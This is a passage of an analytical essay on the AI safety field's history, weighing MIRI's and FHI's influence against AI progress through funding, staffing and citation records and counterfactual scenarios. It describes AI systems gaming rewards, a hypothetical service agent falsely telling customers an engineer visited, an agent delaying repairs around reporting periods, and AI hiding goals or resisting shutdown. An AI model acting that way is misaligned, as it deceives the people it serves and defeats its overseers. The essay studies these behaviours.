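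It is less clear where Hinton got his explanation of why a machine might turn on people. He told Rothman (2023), in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He’s Built*, that getting more control is a subgoal that helps with almost every goal. Omohundro and Bostrom had published that argument years before. Hinton illustrates it with a baby who repeatedly drops a spoon to make its mother pick it up, which suggests that he had at least thought the argument through for himself. But he could have learned it from Bostrom, or from Ilya Sutskever, his former student and a co-founder of OpenAI, with whom he talked regularly.

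Bengio's case is better documented, because he wrote about it within months. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalls that he read *Human Compatible* before publication and understood the argument, but still felt good about his work. Human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel threatening. He also thought it would be hard to design safety measures for machines that nobody could yet describe. When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures, but within a month or two it had impressed him, and GPT-4 impressed him more. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 percent confidence.

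Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* says he had been interested in the subject for about a decade. He and Hinton had also signed the mild open letter of 2015. A decade of interest, a book and a letter had not changed what either of them worked on, but a few months with the new language models did. Progress was clearly necessary for these two researchers, but their cases can't show that it would have been enough, because they already knew the arguments when it came.

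Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award for deep learning with Hinton and Bengio and saw the same models, but unlike them, he remained confident that people would always control the machines they build. Knowing a lot about neural networks and watching them improve doesn't make everyone worry.

The Puerto Rico conference came more than seven years before ChatGPT. If acceptance among established researchers had depended on Hinton and Bengio, it would have come about eight years later than it did.

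### What companies would have paid for anyway

Even researchers who never worry about extinction have to make their systems do what people want, and engineers kept running into this problem long before it had a name. In 1981 a program called Eurisko won a naval war game with a fleet of small ships that couldn't move, many of which were there only to draw fire. The organizers changed the rules, and the next year it won again by sinking its own damaged ships. In 1998 two Danish researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a target but didn't penalize it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns the reward without doing what the designer wanted.

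Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell solved the cyclist's problem in 1999. They gave each situation s a score Φ(s), such as its closeness to the target, and paid the machine only for changes in the score:

F(s, s′) = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next situation and γ, a number no greater than 1, sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 1, the bonuses a cyclist collects by riding in a circle add up to zero. They proved that bonuses of this form never change which behaviour is best. This was useful work on a small alignment problem, and they did it before MIRI existed, to make learning faster.

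Many goals are too hard to write down as a score, so researchers also tried using people's feedback. In 2008 Bradley Knox and Peter Stone at the University of Texas introduced TAMER, a method in which a person watches a program play Tetris and signals approval or disapproval. The program learns to predict those signals and picks the move with the highest predicted approval. Knox and Stone wanted people who couldn't program to be able to teach machines, and wanted the machines to need less practice. Stone was also on Horvitz's panel, so he knew about the worries over control, but TAMER didn't depend on them. By 2011 groups in France and Germany were training systems from preferences between pairs of behaviours.

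The version that the industry adopted came from a 2017 paper, "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences". People watched two short clips of a machine's behaviour and chose the better one. The researchers trained a second network to predict those choices, using the rule:

P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

R(A) is the total reward the network assigns to clip A. If A's total is higher than B's by 1, the rule predicts that people will choose A about 73 percent of the time. The machine then practises to earn as much predicted reward as it can. The researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

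"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" cited Bostrom's book among the reasons for the work, and four of its six authors, Christiano, Leike, Legg and Amodei, had ties to the safety community. OpenAI later used the method on language models. In 2022 its testers preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, although GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger. A company could want a result like that without believing that AI might cause human extinction.

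Somebody else would probably have combined TAMER's approach with deep learning one to three years later. There were also other ways to make language models follow instructions. In 2021, researchers at Google did this by training a model on dozens of ordinary language tasks rewritten as instructions. Christiano has argued that his work on human feedback had only a modest effect on the pace of AI, partly because companies would have found other ways to make their models useful.

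This history makes it harder to treat deep learning's progress as a separate explanation for researchers' alarm. ChatGPT alarmed Bengio, and people from the safety community had developed training from human feedback, which was part of what made ChatGPT good. Without MIRI and FHI, ChatGPT might have come later or been less impressive. Hinton's alarm is easier to attribute to progress alone, because PaLM, which helped alarm him, could explain jokes without any training from human feedback.

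Companies would have spent more on fixing the alignment faults that cost them money. The table gives a rough guess at what they would have done about each part of alignment without pressure from a safety movement.

| Fault in the system | What the company would notice | Would it have paid for a fix? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores instructions | Customers leave | Yes, immediately |
| Gives offensive or dangerous answers | Bad publicity and lawsuits | Yes, after the first scandal |
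| Cheats on its tasks | Software that doesn't work | Yes, once it sold systems that work unsupervised |
| Flatters users | Very little, since many users like it | Only in blatant cases |
| Does work that people can't check | Nothing, until something fails | Late |
| Hides its goals or resists shutdown | Nothing, until an incident | Very little |

The lower rows are closest to what worried MIRI and FHI. A company would underinvest in them even if it believed in the danger, because it can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose, using invented numbers, that some research would cut the chance of a $100 trillion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. That research would be worth $100 billion to the world. But a company worth $500 billion would reduce its own expected losses by only $0.5 billion, so it would reject the research if it cost $1 billion.

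Commercial need would therefore have produced a large field of work on making AI reliable, under some other name. Some of its methods would also have helped with the more distant dangers. But a company that already has reliable products has little reason to ask whether its methods will still work on a system more capable than its staff.

### What alarmed researchers found waiting

People who credit the two institutions can accept most of this and still reply that an alarmed researcher needs something to read and someone to work with. Häggström (2024) supports the first point in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. He admits that *Superintelligence* predates generative AI, but still calls the arguments of Omohundro and Bostrom the best theory available of the goals advanced machines would have. Häggström is a mathematician who places himself on the safety side, so he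 is not a neutral judge. But Hinton had no reason to flatter Bostrom, and his point about control has the same structure as these arguments.

Bengio's account supports the reply too. After the new models alarmed him, he read more about AI safety, and only then concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He thanks David Krueger and Sören Mindermann, among others, for help with the essay. Both had earlier written papers with FHI researchers. In spring 2023, he signed a letter from the Future of Life Institute that asked for more caution about systems stronger than GPT-4.

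Even researchers who disliked MIRI's approach knew about it. One who later worked on safety at OpenAI recalls starting before reading *Superintelligence*, with different tools and intuitions from MIRI's. But this researcher soon spent months talking with Christiano, and learned a lot from people already in the field.

Deep learning's progress would almost certainly have made established researchers take alignment seriously by 2023, and Russell or Selman might well have done so some years earlier. The arguments would probably have been easier to replace than the people trained to work on the problem. Good and Wiener had published many of the arguments by 1970, and several thousand frightened experts would have worked out most of the rest within a year or two. Training researchers takes much longer. A student who started a doctorate on alignment because of ChatGPT would finish it in about 2028,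 and without the earlier field, few professors could have supervised it.

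## What do publication, citation and funding records show?

Budgets and staff lists are dated, so they help check people's accounts of who persuaded whom. If MIRI and FHI built the field, it should have grown first among people close to them. If advances in AI alarmed researchers independently, growth should have followed those advances and appeared in many places at once. The first explanation fits the records better until about 2022, and the second fits better after that. But any count of the field depends on what it includes, and the usual definition favours the two institutions. Most of these counts use the label "AI safety", which covers alignment along with misuse, policy and some other dangers.

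### Two small budgets

MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists its tax returns from its founding in 2000 onwards, and ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* gives totals from the returns for 2010 to 2024. MIRI spent $645,000 in 2010 and $1.3 million in 2012. Its spending fell to $702,000 in 2013, after it sold the Singularity Summit, and first passed $2 million in 2017. Spending then rose to $7.7 million in 2020 and has stayed between $5 million and $7 million a year since.

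The institute's early budget was small, and losing one or two donors in those years could have closed it. In 2007 three donors, including Thiel, gave a total of $323,000. In 2009 the institute lost about $119,000 to theft, almost a fifth of that year's income. In early 2011 it told GiveWell that it paid Yudkowsky about $80,000 a year, its president $60,000 and the researcher Anna Salamon $36,000.

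The grants that Sandberg lists for FHI between 2005 and 2016 total a little over £4 million. Apart from the Martin School's share, the money came in equal parts from private donors and from Amlin, a reinsurance company. Amlin wanted to know whether insurers were taking a shared risk by all using the same catastrophe models, so its money had little to do with AI.

FHI raised most of its money after *Superintelligence* was published. Its researchers received $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute's first round of grants in 2015, and Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 grant was about three times what FHI had raised in its first decade, and was then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty. Much of that grant went unspent because the faculty limited hiring, so FHI's income in those years overstates what it could do.

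### The whole field's money

AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post by Sebastian Farquhar, estimated spending from 2014 to 2016 and forecast it for 2017. Farquhar added up the budgets of organizations explicitly trying to reduce the risk of extinction from superintelligent machines. For companies, he guessed how much of their researchers' time went to safety and assumed each full-time researcher cost $300,000 a year. He tried to count money in the year people spent it, which could be well after a donor announced it.

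Later estimates use other methods. Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, written in 2023 and updated in January 2025, mostly adds up the published grants of the main funders. It also quotes an estimate for 2019 from the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists what each large funder gave in 2025 and expects to give in 2026. The table shows these figures alongside MIRI's own spending.

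| Year | MIRI | Whole field | MIRI's share | What the field figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.95m | $1.75m | 54% | Spending on safety |
| 2015 | $1.65m | $3.28m | 50% | Spending on safety |
| 2016 | $1.76m | $6.56m | 27% | Spending on safety |
| 2019 | $6.05m | About $40m | 15% | Spending by effective altruists |
| 2024 | $6.51m | $111m | 6% | Grants by the main funders |
| 2025 | $7.1m (planned) | About $550m | 1% | Grants by the main funders |

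In 2014, MIRI and FHI did almost all the work that Farquhar counted. By 2016, more than 50 organizations had some kind of safety programme. By 2025, MIRI was a minor part of the field and FHI had closed. The funders in the bulletin expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. That includes $1 billion from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing to the field in 2025.

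These totals are rough. One reader of McAleese's overview projected $189 million for 2024, but McAleese later found $111 million in the grant records. The bulletin's figure for Coefficient Giving is $400 million in 2025 alone, while Transformer reported a little over $205 million from January 2024 to late 2025. Part of the difference is probably that the bulletin included a second fund, for global catastrophic risks in general. Such errors are far too small to explain the growth since 2014, but they could explain small changes from one year to the next.

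Open Philanthropy supplied 57 percent of the 2024 total and, under its new name, roughly 70 percent in 2025. Karnofsky, who steered its early grants, had learned of the argument through MIRI, and much of this funding therefore reflects a decision that MIRI helped bring about. Open Philanthropy also supplied $5 million of the $20 million that the US National Science Foundation announced for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024.

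The cause's success also contributed to MIRI's growth after 2017. By that year Open Philanthropy was aiming to cover about half of MIRI's annual budget, so MIRI's budget of $6 million in 2019 is not evidence of how much it had done to create the cause.

### Why 2014 to 2016 settles so little

According to Farquhar's figures, spending almost doubled in 2015 and doubled again in 2016. The cause is hard to identify because nearly all the candidates fall within about two and a half years. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, and Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence* that July. The Puerto Rico conference and Musk's $10 million gift followed in January 2015. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared in June.

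Annual totals can't separate events a few months apart. Spending also lags behind whatever prompted it, because a professor who wins a grant still has to hire someone. Farquhar assumed that researchers with grants from the Future of Life Institute spent none of the money in 2015, 37 percent in 2016 and 31 percent in 2017, so the timing of part of the 2016 rise depends on that assumption.

AlphaGo can't have started the growth, because spending had already nearly doubled by the time AlphaGo played Lee. The growth could still have come from earlier progress in image recognition, which began in 2012 and made DeepMind worth buying.

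In *The AI Safety Landscape*, a post on an investor's blog, Peter (2016) recalled that in mid-2014 Yudkowsky could still complain, somewhat plausibly, that virtually nobody outside MIRI was working on extinction risks from AI. By 2016, Peter wrote, a talk by someone from MIRI was hard to tell apart from one by someone with mainstream AI credentials. Peter thought *Superintelligence* had set off much of the change. This is only an impression, from a writer who knew the movement well, but it dates from before ChatGPT, when fewer people had a reason to make the history look neater.

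MIRI's income fits the timing of *Superintelligence* less closely. Anyone persuaded by the book in the summer of 2014 could have given to MIRI, but its revenue fell from $1.7 million in 2013 to $1.1 million in 2014, according to ProPublica. Revenue recovered to $1.7 million in 2015, reached $2.4 million in 2016, and more than doubled to $5.9 million in 2017, three years after the book. If the book did bring in large sums, it seems to have done so mainly by making the subject respectable to big funders, who then took a year or more to act.

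The jump in 2017 also had a cause unrelated to either explanation. Cryptocurrency prices soared that year, and several people who had become rich from them gave to MIRI, as Timelines records. The same thing happened on a larger scale in 2021. An anonymous cryptocurrency investor gave MIRI $15.6 million, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave about $4 million, and the year's revenue reached $25.6 million. Revenue fell to $1.9 million in 2022. These donors gave when they had money, rather than in response to a new argument or AI system, and some had probably been convinced for years.

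Most of the growth in AI safety spending in 2015 came from MIRI and the first few researchers in industry. In 2016 much of it came from university projects that the Future of Life Institute funded. By the end of that year, Google DeepMind had only three or four full-time safety researchers, and OpenAI and Google Brain had perhaps one each. Several important industry researchers had come from MIRI, FHI or the Future of Life Institute. If deep learning had been alarming large numbers of researchers, the companies where they could see it most clearly should have had bigger safety teams.

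However, Farquhar counted only projects that identified themselves with AI safety or that people in the field identified for him. He would have missed a worried engineer who tested how image classifiers fail but didn't publicize the work. The count therefore had to begin with MIRI and FHI, even if others were doing similar work.

### Staff before and after ChatGPT

ChatGPT's release is a cleaner test, because no famous book or conference on AI safety coincided with it. About 400 people worked full time on AI safety in 2022, 300 on technical research and 100 on policy and other non-technical work. By September 2025 the total had reached about 1,100, as technical staff doubled to roughly 600 and non-technical staff grew fivefold to roughly 500. The number of researchers who label their Google Scholar profiles "AI governance" rose even faster, from 45 to more than 300.

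Most of this growth in technical research would probably have happened without ChatGPT. A curve fitted to the 2022 data predicted 484 technical staff in 2025, and a new count found 620. The difference of 136 people is just over a fifth of the total, and some of it may come from organizations that the old count had missed.

The founding dates of research groups support the same conclusion. Of the 69 technical groups in the 2025 count, 16 began between 2000 and 2020, 23 in 2021 or 2022, and 25 in 2023 or 2024. The sharp rise therefore came before ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022. GPT-3, released in 2020, and the cryptocurrency money of 2021 are more plausible causes. Several of the new groups had founders who already worked in the field. Timelines notes that Dario and Daniela Amodei and Paul Christiano left OpenAI around the start of 2021, the Amodeis to start Anthropic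 and Christiano to start the Alignment Research Center.

All of these counts rely on websites and guesses, and they cover only people at organizations known for AI safety, so they miss academics who do similar work under another name and many groups in China. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that the count gave it 10 technical staff when the true number was about 18. In the other direction, a researcher at Cambridge thought only about a quarter of the 25 people listed for one institute there worked on the risks from very advanced AI. The counts are least reliable for the early years. Google DeepMind is listed with a founding date of 2010 and a single staff figure of 30, which is several times the size of its safety group in 2016. Groups that closed long ago are also easy to overlook, which makes recent growth look steeper than it was.

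Funding took longer to increase after ChatGPT. Going by the estimates above, it rose about 23-fold between 2014 and 2019 but less than threefold between 2019 and 2024, then rose sharply in 2025. ChatGPT may still be the main reason for the 2025 increase, since large foundations need time to hire people who can choose grants. The field also lost one of its largest donors just as public interest in it began to grow quickly. The FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund tied to a cryptocurrency exchange, had given about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022, according to McAleese, but the exchange went bankrupt on 11 November, less than three weeks before ChatGPT came out.

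At first, MIRI did not visibly benefit from the surge of interest. Its revenue was $1.9 million in 2023 and $1.5 million in 2024, both lower than in 2016. It had more than $15 million in reserve and may not have been trying hard to raise more. Still, most of the money that came after ChatGPT went to newer organizations, which suggests that the cause could by then grow without MIRI.

Applications to join the field rose much faster than jobs. MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced ones, accepted about 60 of the 460 people who applied for the summer of 2023. Transformer reports that by late 2025 its applications had increased about twentyfold in three years, and it was almost as hard to get into as Harvard. The number of technical jobs only doubled over roughly the same period. Most of the people able to train the newcomers had entered the field before ChatGPT, when people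 usually entered through MIRI, FHI or someone those institutes had influenced.

The estimate of how long the field would have been delayed with only three of Ngo's eleven founders (Bostrom, Hanson and Dai) used an invented doubling time of two years. These growth rates can replace it. The fitted curve for technical staff rises by 21 percent a year, so it doubles every 3.6 years, which gives a delay of 6.8 years. Spending doubled about every year between 2014 and 2016, which would give a delay of about two years.

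The longer estimate of the delay is probably more accurate for trained researchers and the shorter one for funding, because a donor can double a grant much faster than a professor can train a student. Both estimates are too long for the period after 2022, when many people became interested without anyone having to recruit them.

### What citations could prove

Citations seem well suited to measuring influence because authors use them to name the work they relied on, but counting them requires a rule for which works belong to MIRI or FHI. A sensible rule is to count a cited work for an institution if at least one author held a post there when it came out. "Corrigibility" would then count for both. Bostrom's papers from 2002 and 2003 would count for neither, because FHI did not exist yet. Omohundro's 2008 paper on why machines would protect themselves would not count either.

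Papers are harder to attribute to an institution when researchers change jobs. Jan Leike and Paul Christiano, who co-wrote "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017), had earlier ties to FHI and MIRI respectively. Counting only affiliations at the time of publication credits the paper to OpenAI and DeepMind, while including former staff and collaborators makes it evidence of FHI's and MIRI's influence. The stricter count suits a question about what MIRI and FHI published, but it leaves out their role in drawing people into the field, which was one of the main things they did.

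A similar problem affects *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper distinguishes itself from MIRI's work by promising experiments on practical problems in modern machine learning. That same summer, MIRI announced its own machine learning agenda, which covered several of the same or closely related problems. MIRI did little with this agenda, apparently because the researchers responsible for it left. Anyone who later took up these problems could cite the more respectable paper from Google and OpenAI and never mention MIRI.

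Researchers also stop citing the source of an idea as it becomes familiar, which Merton called "obliteration by incorporation". Few authors who call a system "aligned" give a reference for the word. The loss compounds over generations of papers. If 30 percent of the papers that build on a work also cited the older source behind it (an invented figure), only 9 percent would cite that source after two steps, and fewer than 3 percent after three. InstructGPT, the language model that OpenAI trained on human feedback in 2022, was already at least two steps from *Superintelligence*, by way of the 2017 paper, which cited the book. Finding few citations of the early work in a recent paper would therefore be weak evidence about whether that work mattered.

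Other citations exaggerate influence. An author may cite *Superintelligence* in an opening paragraph to show that a problem is serious, then use nothing from it. The citation in the 2017 paper might reflect a real motive for the project or just courtesy to a well-known book, and it would look the same either way.

Much of the field's work doesn't appear in publication or citation records. MIRI's early papers received almost no citations, while LessWrong drew a large readership. In 2023, the AI researcher David Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. According to Transformer, they typically answered that they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, or were too busy. In 2018, MIRI decided to keep most of its new research private by default, and its spending doubled over the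 next two years while it published less.

Companies also hide work. A former OpenAI employee described teams of policy, legal and communications staff searching research papers for anything unflattering, which discouraged people from starting some projects. A count of published papers would miss these projects, which may have been the ones closest to the safety movement's concerns.

Safety researchers have also failed to cite other people's work. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers who study the inner workings of neural networks "reinvent" methods already in the academic literature. A citation map based on the newcomers' papers would make the safety field look more independent of other research than it was, and would omit some of the academics who could have done its work instead.

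Missing citations are occasionally good evidence of independence. The legal scholar Richard Posner discussed the danger from very capable AI at some length in *Catastrophe*, a 2004 book on large risks. According to a later post on MIRI's blog, his analysis was probably independent of the "Bostrom-Yudkowsky tradition that dominates the topic today" (quoted in Timelines). Posner also reasoned differently, worrying that machines might become self-aware and refuse to be "bossed around by a dumber species". Someone outside that tradition could therefore reach a similar worry by 2004, four years after MIRI's founding and a year before FHI's. But no organization or research programme grew out of his book.

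### How much depends on the definition

Most of these disagreements arise because people define AI safety differently. Universities do a lot of research on making AI systems reliable and understandable, and much of it might help with more dangerous systems later. One rough calculation put the academic contribution about equal to that of effective altruists, even after heavily discounting loosely related work. A safety researcher replied that effective altruists had probably done about 70 percent of the valuable work, because people working on other problems seldom solve this one by accident. Both estimates are guesses, and the second comes from someone judging their own community.

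McAleese estimated that academic work on AI safety cost between $220,000 and $64 million a year, with a best guess of about $1 million. The low figure includes only academics within effective altruism. If it is right, universities did almost nothing about AI safety outside the circle that MIRI and FHI had helped to create. The high figure adds relevant work by everyone else, and it exceeds the $46 million that Open Philanthropy gave in 2023.

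## Would a cause that arose later have been the same cause?

Without MIRI and FHI, university research on making AI reliable might have made up almost the whole field for years, and people might have called it quality control. If we estimated that the cause would have arrived four years late, for example, we still wouldn't know what the people in it would have feared, which methods they would have used or who would have funded them.

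### A quiet world

David Manheim, who works on AI policy and catastrophic risks, has written an unusually detailed story about such a world. In it, Yudkowsky never talks to Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman. Hinton and Russell never start to worry, and nobody outside science fiction takes human-level AI seriously. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic don't exist.

AlexNet still appears, but companies take years longer to buy the chips and refit their data centres. Google, Microsoft and a few Chinese companies do most of the research. They use reinforcement learning to route traffic and run advertising auctions, so no machine plays Go on television. Engineers struggling with machine translation still invent the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but nobody talks about scaling it up.

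In one possible history, cloud companies begin selling language models in 2021 as a routine product. Engineers think the models are just good at mimicking text. Nobody trains them on human judgments, because the judgments are expensive to collect and the compliance department can add a blacklist later. Vendors offer to "align" a model with a customer's brand voice, but they only mean that its output will vary less.

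In this scenario, the first embarrassing failures come in 2025. A telephone company scores its automated customer-service agent on how many complaints it closes per minute, and the agent learns to tell customers that an engineer has already visited and found no fault. The company apologizes, and vendors add monitoring dashboards. In 2026, an agent in charge of warehouse robots learns to put off repairs until just after a reporting period ends. A few laboratories start paying for research on badly specified goals because breakdowns cost money. Regulators write narrow rules after each scandal, and vendors advertise "variance control" instead of safety.

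Chips have kept improving, so when companies finally notice how much better larger models work, they can build one the size of GPT-4 for a few million dollars instead of a hundred million. They then go through several generations very quickly. By 2027 they are using extremely capable, badly aligned models internally while outsiders believe progress has stalled. Safety doesn't look urgent until 2028, when the models already run much of logistics and finance.

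Manheim says that none of this is evidence. He wrote the story to challenge another imaginary history that he thinks people accept too easily, in which a world without Yudkowsky gets slower AI and more time to make it safe. The story works as a challenge but removes far more than MIRI and FHI. Hassabis wanted to build AGI for reasons of his own, and Russell had been asking since 1995 what would happen if AI succeeded. One reader suggested that the story might need more than one departure from real history.

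The cheap catch-up certainly needs an extra assumption. Manheim supposes that ASML, the Dutch company with a monopoly on the most advanced chip-making machines, licenses its technology to other firms during the pandemic, partly under pressure from European regulators. Even that may not be enough. The cost of a model would have to halve about every eight months to fall from $100 million in 2023 to $5 million in 2026. The price of computing power has usually taken two years or more to halve, so most of the saving would have to come from better training methods, and engineers in a quiet world would have less reason to look for them. The catch-up would probably be slower than Manheim imagines.

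His account of the accidents is more convincing because it doesn't depend on any of these assumptions. Fixing the telephone company's scoring rule gives an engineer no reason to think that a more capable system might resist being fixed.

### A world much like ours

A commenter on the story expected much smaller differences, guessing that a world without Yudkowsky, Bostrom or any direct replacement would look a lot like ours, at least up to 2025. Other people and companies would be in the lead, and AI progress might be six months to a year behind, with less attention to catastrophe and less work on alignment. Introductory philosophy courses already covered thinking machines, Deep Blue had been a major cultural event, and Kurzweil and Moravec were forecasting when computers would overtake people. Researchers with better neural networks would have tried them on Go and on conversation without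 anyone's encouragement. Yudkowsky introduced founders to investors, but many people were looking for introductions like these, and others would have made them a little later or a little less well.

Manheim replied that this treats technology as predetermined. He said solar power was possible in the 1970s and 1980s, but people mostly dropped it for a couple of decades. He doubted that Microsoft and Facebook would have concentrated on language models, given their goals. He also thought the commenter was ignoring founder effects, the lasting influence of whoever starts something. Companies whose founders worried about AI from the start behave very differently from the others. Engineers elsewhere would not have adopted ideas that took a decade of debate to develop if that debate had never happened. Some intelligent people have heard for years that language models are becoming more general and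 still don't believe it. Without the debate, they would see each failure as another error rate to reduce.

The commenter has the better case about the speed of AI. *Transformer* points out that less than ten years ago a university could have trained a language model on a handful of graphics chips, and that Google had introduced the transformer a year before OpenAI's breakthrough with GPT. Companies already wanted better translation and search. Language models were therefore cheaper to try than solar power was in 1980, and closer to a paying market.

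Manheim has the better case about alignment, and the commenter partly concedes it by expecting less work on the subject. But Manheim's comparison between companies is weaker than it looks, because people who worried about AI chose to work at companies that shared the worry. Without those companies, some of them would have taken their concern to Google or a university.

Another reader imagined how the alarm might have started without any of the founders. Replika, the companion chatbot company, might have stumbled on large language models. Some users might then have killed themselves, leading conservatives or the US government to ask what values the machines had. The reader quickly decided this was unlikely, since badly behaved chatbots at Meta had prompted little such effort. A scandal like this would more likely have produced rules on age limits and liability.

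### Matthews and his critics

A similar disagreement arose in 2026 over *The AI people have been right a lot*, an essay by the former journalist Dylan Matthews. He recalled going to the 2015 effective altruism conference and finding that nearly everyone wanted to talk about AI. He wrote an article for *Vox* worrying that a movement able to help the world's poorest people was wasting its efforts on a technology that didn't exist. He now considers it extremely obvious that he was wrong.

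Part of his reasoning in 2015 was that if the danger were real, computer scientists would be putting out big joint statements about it. But thousands of people had signed the open letter from the Puerto Rico conference about seven months earlier. If a journalist who covered this movement could overlook the letter, or think it too mild to count, the subject was still far from generally accepted.

Matthews names people he met there who went on to do important work. Chris Olah more or less founded mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a neural network do, and co-founded Anthropic. Amanda Askell, then a philosophy student, became responsible for the personality of Anthropic's model Claude. Buck Shlegeris founded the nonprofit Redwood Research. Matthews now works for Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of this field, so he has some incentive to view the field favorably.

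A sceptic answered that predicting AI's progress is different from changing its course. They thought that films had already spread the idea of hostile machines, and that firms would have done the safety work, including interpretability, anyway because customers dislike systems they can't understand. In Australia, where a safety group had lobbied for a government AI safety institute, official statements seemed to focus on deepfake pornography and jobs.

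Defenders listed what they thought would be missing: well-staffed government institutes, independent groups that test new models, training programmes for researchers, and a good deal of policy work. Much of this had relied on people willing to take lower pay. But another participant complained that the list didn't address the sceptic's main doubt, whether somebody else would have done these things.

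As a rough test, one defender counted citations to each company's recent interpretability papers. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had more than OpenAI, and all three were far ahead of everyone else. If customers' dislike of black boxes were driving this research, companies with similar customers should do similar amounts of it. The count came from a quick search, and big research groups collect more citations in any subject, but the pattern fits the founders' interests better than customer demand.

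Redwood's best-known work, on control, is another plausible case. It studies how to get useful work out of an AI system safely even if the system is secretly working against its users. Companies have little commercial reason to pay for such research before an incident. One defender suspected that this research was fairly dependent on Redwood, though nobody in the exchange had looked closely.

### The fear of extinction

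The idea that machines might end humanity would have survived without the two institutions. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes Wiener's 1960 warning of a coming "catastrophe" of machine dominance, and concludes that existential risk is inherent in how people conceive of AI. Hinton's experience also supports this, since his own work on hardware gave him a reason to expect machines to outdo people.

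It is easy to imagine a field in which loss of control was less central. Horvitz's Stanford programme listed it as one of 18 topics. The most natural definition of AI safety would cover any research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that this definition doesn't fit how the field's own researchers and organizations talk. A field that had grown out of product testing or university computer science would have had less reason to define itself more narrowly. It would probably have put biased decisions, unreliable software and takeover by machines on the same list, with takeover near the bottom until about 2023.

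Beliefs about how quickly AI would advance might also have differed. The researcher Ben Garfinkel has criticized the classic arguments for conflating a sudden jump to human-level AI with a sudden jump from there to superintelligence, which makes a catastrophic leap seem more likely than it is. One writer worried that people who first encounter the subject through a story about an overnight takeover keep thinking in those terms, even if they disagree with the story. Someone who first encountered it through GPT-2, then saw GPT-3 and GPT-4 arrive over several years, would more naturally start by expecting gradual change.

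### Mathematics, or the machines of 2010

From 2013 MIRI studied idealized agents, imaginary machines that always choose the best action given their goals and beliefs. This was sensible when its researchers didn't know what advanced AI would be made of. A cause that began in 2018 would have had neural networks to experiment on, so few of its members would have started with theorems. It might also have avoided some of the distrust that Transformer reports among established academics, some of whom wrote off people on LessWrong as overconfident beginners because of claims popular there, such as that AIs will be rational agents or might base decisions on what other imagined AIs would do.

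The main worries seem to depend less on this mathematics than the critics suppose. The OpenAI safety researcher who started before reading *Superintelligence* had a background in numerical algorithms, where every calculation contains small errors. The researcher thought that many of Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's intuitions needed some adjusting to apply to systems with such errors, but that this wasn't hard.

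Someone else has imagined a small organization, founded around 2010, that studied how to make scaled-up versions of that year's best AI systems probably safe. Much of its work would have led nowhere, because deep learning soon replaced the methods it was studying. But early concrete results might have attracted researchers and money that it could have switched to neural networks. Or it might have become a laughing stock by 2015 and discredited the subject as well. It might also have been too inflexible to switch, while crowding out anyone who wanted to work on deep learning.

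In the worst case, more established people would have taken over the field. Eric Drexler had popularized nanotechnology as the building of tiny machines atom by atom. By this account, once government money arrived, academics and industry representatives pushed him out, spent the money on ordinary materials science and called that nanotechnology. Something similar could have happened to alignment, with the name applied to routine software testing.

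A reply to this suggestion proposed a safer project for such a group: building datasets and public leaderboards, which stay useful when methods change. ImageNet supports the idea. Researchers released this collection of labelled photographs in 2009, when neural networks were out of fashion, and three years later AlexNet became famous for its results on it. A similar dataset of human preferences would have suited almost any approach to alignment and cost little to build, but hardly any existed before 2020. A group that built one in 2010 would very likely have reached machine learning researchers sooner than MIRI did. But it takes hindsight to know which dataset to build, and Weld and Etzioni had already tried practical safety work on contemporary software in 1994 without starting a field.

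### Effective altruists, rationalists and safety teams

The field's social world is probably its most accidental feature, since nothing about neural networks required it. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the online forums, takes a job building language models and then notices that the same community has shaped every step. The study calls ideas from effective altruism, longtermism (the view that influencing the far future matters most) and existential risk "foundational" to the field. It traces how the community sustains itself through forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. According to Transformer, effective altruists are only a small part of global health and animal welfare work but dominate AI safety, partly because they got there so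 early.

Some insiders consider careful reasoning the founders' greatest contribution to the cause. One argued that without Yudkowsky and others, passionate people would have followed whatever ideas spread best, avoided offending allies and panicked. Another agreed that the alternative might have been a movement concerned only with product safety. But a third pointed out that subcultures commonly think themselves unusually virtuous in this way, so members should discount the feeling. A fourth thought that the movement's own members who work for AI companies go along with their allies in just this way.

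A cause that began in university departments would have moved more slowly, with more peer review and fewer people willing to give up a career for it. It would also have had some of the trust that most Americans place in scientists. Its members would have been less likely to share houses, friends and a funder with the people they were supposed to check.

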